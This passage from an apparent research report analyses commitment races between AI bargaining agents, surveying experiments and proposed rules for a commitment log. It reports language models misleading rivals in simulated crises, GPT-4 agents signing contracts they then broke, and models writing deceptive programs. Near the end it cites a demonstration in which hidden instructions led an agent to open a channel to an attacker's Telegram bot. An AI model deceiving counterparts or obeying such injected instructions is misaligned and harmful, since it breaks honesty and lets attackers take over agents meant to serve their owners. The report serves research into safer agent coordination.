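The games also involved no commitments in this report's sense, because a side could break its announcement with no penalty beyond damage to its reputation. The results are good evidence that these models can think about credibility and will mislead a rival in a game that rewards it, but weak evidence about commitment races, because neither side could bind itself before the other.

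Payne's games also gave no clear evidence that moving first helps. He labelled one side the aggressor in every game, but both sides chose simultaneously. The aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, and 18 fair coin flips would give at least 10 heads about 41% of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and Payne expected the three models he tested to be out of date soon.

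### Contracts between language models

*FRP-38*, a project of the blockchain research organization Flashbots, tested whether language models would use binding commitments to cooperate. Its agents ran on Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They played three games: the Prisoner's Dilemma; a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund; and a harvest game, in which picking too many apples now leaves fewer for later. The agents could propose and accept contracts from a fixed set, and the experimenters compared different commitment devices and mixtures of models.

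With contracts, the agents cooperated much more in the simple games and reached the best result for the group. In the more complex games, the benefit varied with how well the underlying model could reason. The project's public summary doesn't give the payoffs with and without contracts, so it is hard to say how large the gain was.

In the harvest game, GPT-4 agents several times proposed or accepted a contract that restricted picking while they were standing among plenty of apples. They then picked the apples anyway and incurred the penalty. GPT-3.5 and Claude agents turned down contracts more often and rarely got into this position. The summary calls GPT-4 "pro-social", but an agent that signs a contract it is about to break is also negotiating carelessly. A public log would soon show other agents which ones sign too easily.

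Contracts can also favor whoever opens the bargaining, as they sometimes did in the 2026 experiment with self-negotiated contracts described earlier. A commitment device that raises the total payoff can therefore still give agents a reason to race.

Other experiments let language models write the commitments themselves. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the source of the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, had them write programs that could read each other's code, as in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. Some of these programs cooperated, some maximized their own payoff, and some were deceptive. This suggests that language models can already write the kind of conditional entry a log would hold, and that they would need to read other agents' entries with suspicion. Players in such games normally submit their programs at the same time, so the results don't show what an agent would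 do if it could post first.

### Agents that learn when to sign

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, used smaller agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. After seeing all the proposals, each agent decides whether to sign. The proposals become binding only if everyone signs. Otherwise, each agent acts as it likes.

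In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose A and B both propose to cooperate and both sign, earning 3 each. If B refuses to sign, both defect and earn 1. If B proposes to defect, A refuses to sign and they again earn 1. Neither can gain by changing its plan, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium is better for either of them. They can still end up defecting, as they would without the device, because neither can make the deal binding alone.

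The agents also learn how their own proposals affect the others' willingness to sign. In one version of the training they can see how the others make decisions, and in another they have to estimate it. Zhu and colleagues report that agents trained this way learned faster and earned more than agents trained without any commitment device. They also report that these agents outperformed agents that could pay each other to cooperate and agents that could follow a mediator's advice.

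This device would remove most of the advantage of making an early demand in the 100-unit game. If A proposes 60 for itself, B can decline to sign, and the two fall back on an even split. If both propose 60, neither signs and neither loses anything. An agent gains nothing by proposing a minute earlier, since no proposal binds until everyone has seen them all. A would recover some leverage if the deal expired without an agreement, because B could then lose 40 units by refusing.

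These agents learned over many rounds in small artificial games, while a language model might meet a counterpart only once and have to work out what a signature means from a page of instructions. Even so, the experiment compares the same kind of agent with and without a commitment device, and evidence about a log needs the same kind of comparison.

### Tests for hasty commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether language models commit too soon. Its main concern is that a model might make a commitment, such as a promise to ignore every offer to renegotiate, that rules out a safe Pareto improvement later. The tests would check whether models recommend such commitments, including when a user asks for them. They would also check whether a model facing a high-stakes decision looks for relevant information before committing, if it has the time and tools to do so.

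The Center also wants to know whether models, in their reasoning, misunderstand the mechanisms, make clear mistakes about what the other side would want, or express too much confidence on points that experts still dispute. It intends to start with ordinary conversations, then move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to richer simulations, including Payne's. It would also test whether giving a model good reading material on the subject improves its behavior.

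The agenda links to a preliminary example but reports no results from these tests. In the Center's experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background. This is an informal impression from researchers who use the models for this work, and it doesn't show how often a model would make a rash commitment. The Center also warns that the failures might appear in only a small share of bargaining situations and that today's models may be a poor guide to later ones. Training models to hesitate could backfire by delaying commitments that would have helped everyone.

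The earlier example, in which A made a hasty demand without knowing about another buyer's offer to B, could serve as a simple test of this kind. If A could find the offer with a one-minute search, an experimenter could measure how often A searched before making its demand, and check whether it stopped searching when the log got faster.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how quickly one agent could see another's binding commitment. To test whether a faster log intensifies a race, researchers would need to run the same agents through the same bargaining task, changing only how quickly commitments become visible and whether the log accepts conditional entries.

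The 100-unit game would work as the task, with a ten-minute deadline and an even split if nobody has posted. The delay could be ten minutes, one minute, ten seconds or one second. At each setting, half of the negotiations would allow only fixed demands, and the other half would also allow conditional entries such as "I accept 50 if you do", making eight conditions in total. The software running the game would have to carry out every entry, because an agent that could back out, as Payne's leaders could, wouldn't be committed.

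The experiment should use a simulated clock, because if a language model takes 20 seconds to read the log and reply, there is no practical difference between a delay of one second and a delay of ten. The software could count a fixed time for each step, such as one second to read the log and one minute to search for the other side's outside offers. Then only the delay would differ between otherwise identical negotiations. The instructions should also be neutral, since an agent told that its reputation depends on never backing down will probably not back down.

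The software could measure "intensify" in all four senses in every condition. It would count the clashes and record when each agent posted, whether it had searched first, and how the money was split. Each agent could also have the same chance to buy a one-second head start, which would show how much it was willing to spend on speed.

A small experiment could detect a big effect. For fixed demands, the earlier model predicts clashes in 4% of negotiations with a ten-minute delay and 19% with a one-minute delay. About 70 negotiations in each condition would usually be enough to detect this difference, or 560 for one pair of AI models across all eight conditions. Distinguishing a one-minute delay from a one-second delay would take tens of thousands of negotiations, because the predicted difference is less than one percentage point. Researchers would also have to vary the wording and the sums,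 since 70 runs of the same prompt might all end the same way.

Which agents are paired also matters. The model assumes that A and B choose independently, but two copies of the same language model might both post in the first second or both wait. Each language model should therefore play against copies of itself, other developers' models, and a simple program that always posts a demand for 60 in the first second. If the language model takes the remaining 40 against this program, as the shopping agents' readiness to accept a first offer might suggest, then an early demand secures the larger share. If it demands 60 anyway, as the leaders in the nuclear games might have done, a faster log would let it see the clash coming but would not prevent it.

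## Which log rules would weaken the race?

The builders of a commitment log will have to choose its rules before anyone has run that experiment. They can at least use the 100-unit game to work out what each rule would encourage agents to do and how agents might get around it.

### Entries that bind only after a delay

*Boomerang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that every commitment entered in the log stay tentative for a fixed time that nobody can shorten. Before that time runs out, the agent sends the log a hash of its final decision to keep or withdraw the entry. The agent adds random text to the decision before hashing it, so that nobody can discover the decision by hashing the likely answers. Afterwards the agent reveals the decision, and the log checks it against the hash. The decision on a later entry may depend on the decision on an earlier one, but not the reverse.

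Suppose the tentative period is one minute, and A and B post demands for 60 a second apart.

| Time | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0:01 | Posts 60 | |
| 0:02 | | Posts 60, not having seen A's entry |
| 0:53 | | Sends the hash of "If A keeps its demand, I withdraw mine" |
| 0:55 | Sends the hash of "I keep my demand" | |
| After 1:02 | Reveals its decision and gets 60 | Reveals its decision and takes 40 |

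On a record-only log without this rule, both would have got nothing. With its conditional decision, B gets 40 if A keeps its demand and 60 if A withdraws. If B insisted on 60 regardless, it would get nothing in the first case and 60 in the second, so B never does worse by making its decision conditional. A can expect B to do this and keep its own demand.

The rule prevents the clash but still rewards posting first. Posting is also no longer risky, because an agent that turns out to be late can withdraw, so both agents post as soon as they can. The author accepts this and aims for "only one race, at the very beginning", after which a faster connection no longer helps. The faster agent still gets 60 every time, so both still have a reason to pay for speed. The rule does give them a minute to study each other's terms and notice less obvious conflicts.

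They can also use that minute to find a better deal. Suppose B realizes halfway through that the two could do a larger job worth 120 if both dropped their demands. A won't withdraw first, since B could then hold it to 40. An extra rule lets B post a tentative offer of 65 for A and 55 for itself, and lets A withdraw its earlier entry only if that offer becomes binding. Both then end up better off. But A could also reject the offer in the hope of a better one, and they could keep haggling until it was too late. The author therefore suggests a cutoff for new offers.

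B may also want a reputation for ruthlessness. If A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will insist on 60 regardless, A does better to withdraw and take 40. B gains from ruthlessness if more than two-thirds of the agents that posted before it back down. One possible fix is to make all agents anonymous, but that would also wipe out good reputations. Another is to erase the identities of ruthless agents, but that would make every new identity look suspicious.

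B could also announce during the tentative period that it will never withdraw. To keep others from believing such announcements, the protocol lets anyone who knows an agent's final decision ahead of time cancel its entry. But B could hire a proxy to add the random text and send the hash. Nobody else could then prove what the decision was, and if the proxy were known to be reliable, A would have to take B's announcement seriously. The author has no solution to this.

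*Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) models a similar arrangement, in which players prepare actions that take effect at a deadline and get chances to revise them at random moments. When two players each prefer a different stable outcome, as A and B do, the game almost always ends in one particular stable outcome, so one side gets its way and the other adapts without a clash. The exceptions are games whose features balance exactly, which may include games between two agents in identical positions.

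Limiting how often agents can revise tentative entries matters because an entry they could revise at any instant would tell the other side very little. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) notes that models of this kind rely on a player being stuck with its prepared action until its next chance to revise, which lets the other safely follow.

### Publishing at intervals and drawing lots

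A log could instead delay when agents see each other's entries. Suppose it collects entries for nine minutes, then publishes them all at once and accepts no more, leaving a minute for an agent that posted nothing to accept the other's terms. In the earlier model, this leaves a single round, which cuts the risk of a clash from 20% on a very fast log to 4% and raises each agent's expected payoff from 40 to 48. An entry posted in the first second also has no more effect than one posted in the ninth minute, so agents have time to think.

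Allowing fewer rounds works badly if the deal expires unless the agents agree, because more rounds then reduce clashes. With a single round, each agent's expected payoff is only 24.

An agent could also avoid the wait by sending its entry and the operator's signed receipt directly to the other agent. The log could counter this by letting agents withdraw entries until publication, so that a receipt would no longer prove that the demand stood. The receipt would still help an agent show that the operator had ignored its entry.

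A second change removes the remaining clashes by having the log publish once, put the entries in random order, and void the later of two incompatible demands.

| | B posts nothing | B posts 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts nothing** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 |
| **A posts 60** | A 60, B 40 | Each gets 60 or 40, and 50 on average |

Posting is now better whatever the other agent does, so both post 60 and each expects 50. Posting faster gains them nothing, even if the deal would otherwise expire. The interval only has to be long enough for the slower agent to post.

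Drawing lots between incompatible demands works only if the log caps what agents can ask for. Suppose two agents are splitting 100, and A asks for 60 while B asks for 90. If A wins the draw, A gets 60 and B gets 40. If B wins, B gets 90 and A gets 10. B averages 65 and A averages 35, so A would want to raise its demand too. Without a cap, both would end up asking for nearly everything, and the draw would decide who got it. The log could instead enforce the smaller of two incompatible demands. Each agent would then gain by asking for slightly less than the other, which would push demands down towards 50. But this works only if the demands are comparable, and nobody can say whether a price of 60 is a smaller demand than delivery by Friday.

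### Buying more lottery tickets

Ordering log entries at random encourages agents to post the same entry many times. This happened on Ethereum in 2020, when its most widely used software, Geth, put transactions that offered the same fee in random order. Trading bots sent masses of identical transactions, hoping one would land directly after a trade they could profit from. The Block's *'Backrunning' bots are driving up Ethereum transaction costs* (2020) reported that the bots had spent about $2.5 million on fees by 20 July and $7.1 million by 12 August.

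Geth's developers changed the software on 29 July to sort these transactions by arrival time. According to Ethereum's developer note *Transaction ordering*, traders then no longer needed to send a hundred copies, but they had a reason to run many empty nodes that only pushed their own transactions to the rest of the network. Repeated entries can also be worthwhile when the fastest wins, if nobody can see an opportunity until some time after it arises. *Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) models this situation with players who pay for each attempt, and uses the number of attempts as a measure of spam.

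In the 100-unit game, if A posts two entries and B posts one, A comes first two-thirds of the time and averages 53.3. With a fee of 0.05 per entry, each agent would keep adding entries until it had posted about 100 and spent 5 units. Each would end up with 45, and neither would gain an advantage.

*Themis Consensus Extension v1* (2026), a design for a blockchain with random ordering, charges a fee for every entry, including failed ones, and suggests a percentage commission on trades. According to the paper, letting everyone buy as many chances as they like doesn't make the lottery fair, since some have more money and can run more accounts. Between two known agents, a simpler remedy is to count one entry each. This is harder when a seller takes demands from anyone, because a company could register fifty agents.

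The agents also need to be able to check that the draw was honest. In the first version of the XRP Ledger, a payment network, an attacker could get ahead of a victim by generating a lower transaction number, according to *Quick Order Fairness* (2023). The developers then began to shuffle transactions with a random value computed from the accepted transactions, so every participant calculates the same order. An agent that could see all the other entries before submitting its own might still try different wordings until the shuffle favoured it. Two agents could avoid this by each contributing a hidden random number, as in the joint lottery that Kalai and colleagues describe.

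Even with an honest shuffle, an operator can leave B's entry out until after publication. *Fair Ordering in Replicated Systems via Streaming Social Choice* (2023) notes that some manipulation remains possible on exchanges that process transactions in unordered batches.

### Sealed entries

An agent could post only the hash of its demand and reveal the text once the log has closed. Blockchain developers do this so that nobody can read a transaction before its place in the order is fixed. On a bargaining log, hiding demands this way would remove the reward for being seen first, because the other agent can't give way to a demand it can't read.

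It would also take away B's chance to react. On a fast, open log, an agent that hesitates for a second may see the other's demand in time to save the deal. With seals, both agents choose without seeing the other's demand, so the risk of a clash is the same as when the log publishes only once. The students in Copenhagen did well when both knew that neither had looked, but they had an obvious midpoint to aim for.

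Agents could get round the seal in several ways. In the simple version of the game, the only possible entry is a demand for 60, so posting any hash reveals the demand. To prevent this, the log would have to require a sealed entry from every agent, even if it was blank. A could also reveal its text early so that B could check it against the hash and give way. *Boomerang*'s cancellation rule would discourage this, but A could hire a proxy here too.

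A might instead refuse to open its entry. If B reveals a demand for 60 first, A can leave its own sealed and take 40. That avoids a clash, but it gives each agent a reason to wait for the other to open first instead of racing. With threshold encryption, several independent parties hold pieces of a key and can open all the entries together, without the agents' help.

### Limits on what agents may post

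A log could reject flat demands and accept only conditional entries, such as "I accept 50 if you do". But A can rewrite a flat demand for 60 as "I accept 60 if you accept 40, and otherwise I refuse to deal", which is the same ultimatum. The rule would need to restrict entries by their effect rather than their wording. For example, it could let agents commit to the most they will ask for, but not to the least they will accept. Committing to a maximum gives A no leverage over B. The rule would also ban the defensive entry "I accept 50 and refuse anything worse", which discourages demands for 60.

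*Boomerang* mentions another limited form, in which each agent says it will give way if it came second. In the 100-unit game, the entry would read, "I demand 60, unless someone posted an incompatible demand before me, in which case I take 40." B can't exploit this by posting an unconditional demand later, since A gives way only to earlier entries. However, the agent has to define "incompatible" in advance. That is easy with two numbers, but it requires foreseeing every entry that others might post.

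Entries could also carry an expiry date. If A's demand lapses a minute before the deal does, B can wait for it to lapse and then split the money evenly, so A gains nothing by posting it. An expiry date also limits the damage from a hasty entry that would otherwise bind an agent for years.

An expiry date can create a new race when a longer agreement comes up for renewal. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, suggests that expiry dates could make ambitious agreements between major powers easier to reach. It cites the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would prove. But if both sides know an agreement will soon expire, they may race for the strongest bargaining position, and the agreement could unravel before it ends.

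The terms that apply after an agreement lapses also matter. In the model in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), the last division reached without conflict becomes the starting point for the next one. Suppose A and B divide 100 units every month, so far evenly, and keep the last agreed terms unless one of them posts a demand. If B gives way to a demand for 60 this month, it gets 40 now and in every later month. If B posts an incompatible demand, it gets nothing this month, but the even split survives. As long as A doesn't try again, B then gets 50 in each later month, so clashing is worthwhile if more than four months remain after this one. A log could weaken this motive to clash by returning every renewal to a neutral starting point, whatever the last terms were.

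The log's rules might also require every demand to include a renegotiation clause, so that two clashing agents can agree on something less harmful. The benefit depends on how much they recover. Suppose two agents that both demand 60 renegotiate and get 40 each, the same as giving way. An agent then loses nothing by posting, and gains 10 if the other holds back. So both post and end up with 40, whereas each would have expected 48 on a log that publishes once and has no such clause. If renegotiation instead led to an even split, both would post and get 50. A renegotiation clause therefore helps on a very fast log only if it leaves each agent with more than 40, and on a log that publishes once only if it leaves each with more than 48.

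### Cancellation windows

Some safeguards apply to the finished agreement instead of the log entries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, recommends cancellation periods for high-value commitments between different organizations' agents. An organization could then contest or undo an agreement in which another agent had exploited its agent, "though only at human speed". The report also suggests that agents get a person's approval before making irreversible or high-value transactions.

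Suppose A posts a demand for 60 of 100 units, B's agent accepts the remaining 40 two seconds later, and B's owner has a day to cancel. If the 100 units will still be available tomorrow and the two would otherwise split them evenly, the owner cancels, and A gains nothing from its quick demand. If the deal is for computing time tonight, cancelling would leave B with nothing, so the owner lets the deal stand. The window also has a drawback for fair agreements, because after an even split B's owner could spend the day looking for an offer of 55 while A has to wait.

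A cancellation window for agreements does not help when two agents make incompatible demands, because there is no agreement to cancel. If the window also covered demands, A's commitment would be less believable, because B would have a reason to hold out and hope that A's owner backed down. Reid and colleagues recommend both cancellation periods and smart contracts that make agents' promises enforceable. The designers of a log that used both would have to decide which kinds of entry people could undo.

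Reid and colleagues warn that human reviewers who receive too many requests start to approve them automatically. Restricting the window to large deals would reduce the number of requests, but an agent could split a deal worth 10,000 into ten deals of 1,000 to stay below the threshold.

### What delay costs

Waiting for a log to publish costs the agents nothing in the 100-unit game because the money keeps its value until the deadline. If the deal instead lost 2% of its value every minute, waiting nine minutes for a single publication would cost about as much as the race it prevented, and each agent would expect about 40 units whether they waited or raced.

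Forethought describes a different drawback, which is that some deals are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out. An insurer will cover a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Forethought's main example is a deal between the United States and China to share future resources. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive advantage from advanced AI and controls 10,000 units, while the other is left with 1. Forethought assumes that both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so at even odds each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. A deal therefore has to give the two sides at least 200 units in total, which leaves 9,800 to share out.

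| Chance that one particular side wins | Share of all resources left over after giving both sides what they need to agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 8.8% |

As it becomes clearer which side is likely to win, that side demands more, and there is less to gain from a deal. An even split suits both sides only if each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. Forethought also shows that if both sides update their beliefs rationally, the expected gain from a deal can only shrink over time, even if one side is already ahead.

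These figures depend on an assumption about how the two sides value resources. If they valued every unit equally, no deal would benefit them at any odds. A one-minute delay would rarely matter in that case either, though a one-year tentative period might. Forethought also takes seriously the danger of deciding too early. It suggests that parties could let a future AI model void a deal it judged poorly conceived, or that society could cap what each person can stake, for example at 10% of their claim on future resources.

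Its argument is about agreements that both sides accept, while a commitment race is about demands that one side imposes. A log could therefore delay one-sided demands but let an agreement bind as soon as both agents sign it, whereas *Boomerang* delays every commitment. The exception would carry some risk. If A can deal with either B or C, C has a reason to sign quickly before B has finished thinking, although that race still ends in a deal that both signatories wanted.

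### Commitments made outside the log

These rules govern only entries on the log, and agents can try to bind themselves elsewhere. *Boomerang* describes this as the hardest part of its proposal. One commenter on the paper argued that whoever moves first would prefer a commitment it can't revoke, and would make one outside the protocol. People already bind themselves by signing contracts, making public announcements or, when haggling, leaving most of their money at home. The author replied that the log only has to deter agents from committing elsewhere, but conceded that this "would require a crazy amount of cooperation".

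The 100-unit game gives a rough idea of the penalty needed to deter commitments made outside the log. On a log that draws lots, A expects 50. If A binds itself to 60 elsewhere and B gives way, A gets 60, so a penalty of more than 10 units would deter this. For an outside demand of 90, the penalty would have to exceed 40. Even without a penalty, A takes a risk, because B may post 60 to the log before hearing of A's demand. A gains on average from an outside demand of 60 only if B hears of it in time and gives way more than five times in six.

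Somebody has to impose the penalty, and each participant would rather leave that burden to the others. An outside smart contract is also easier to detect than an agent that has staked its reputation on never backing down. The author thinks agents would accept such rules most readily early on, before any of them knows whether it will have the power to ignore the rules.

Agents could also protect the log by agreeing to ignore demands made anywhere else. If B has posted that it will give way only to commitments on the log, A gains nothing by committing elsewhere. B has to post this before A commits, and A has to believe it. Otherwise they clash, as they would if B posted a refusal too late.

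An agent might leave the log without its owner intending it to. Reid and colleagues describe how another party's agent, or a web page, could persuade an agent to follow a link or continue the conversation over a different system. In a demonstration they cite, the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection, through which an attacker's bot could message it on Telegram. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each agent to an approved list of services. This would keep an agent from leaving the log by accident, but it would not stop an owner from deliberately committing it elsewhere.

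The rules are hardest to evade if the log controls the money. Suppose A and B put the 100 units in escrow and agree to accept whatever the draw gives them. If A has promised someone else that it will never accept 40, the promise doesn't affect B, because A can no longer refuse. But A could bind itself earlier, by refusing to put anything in escrow until B agrees to give it 60. B could do the same, and they would then be racing over the terms for joining the log.
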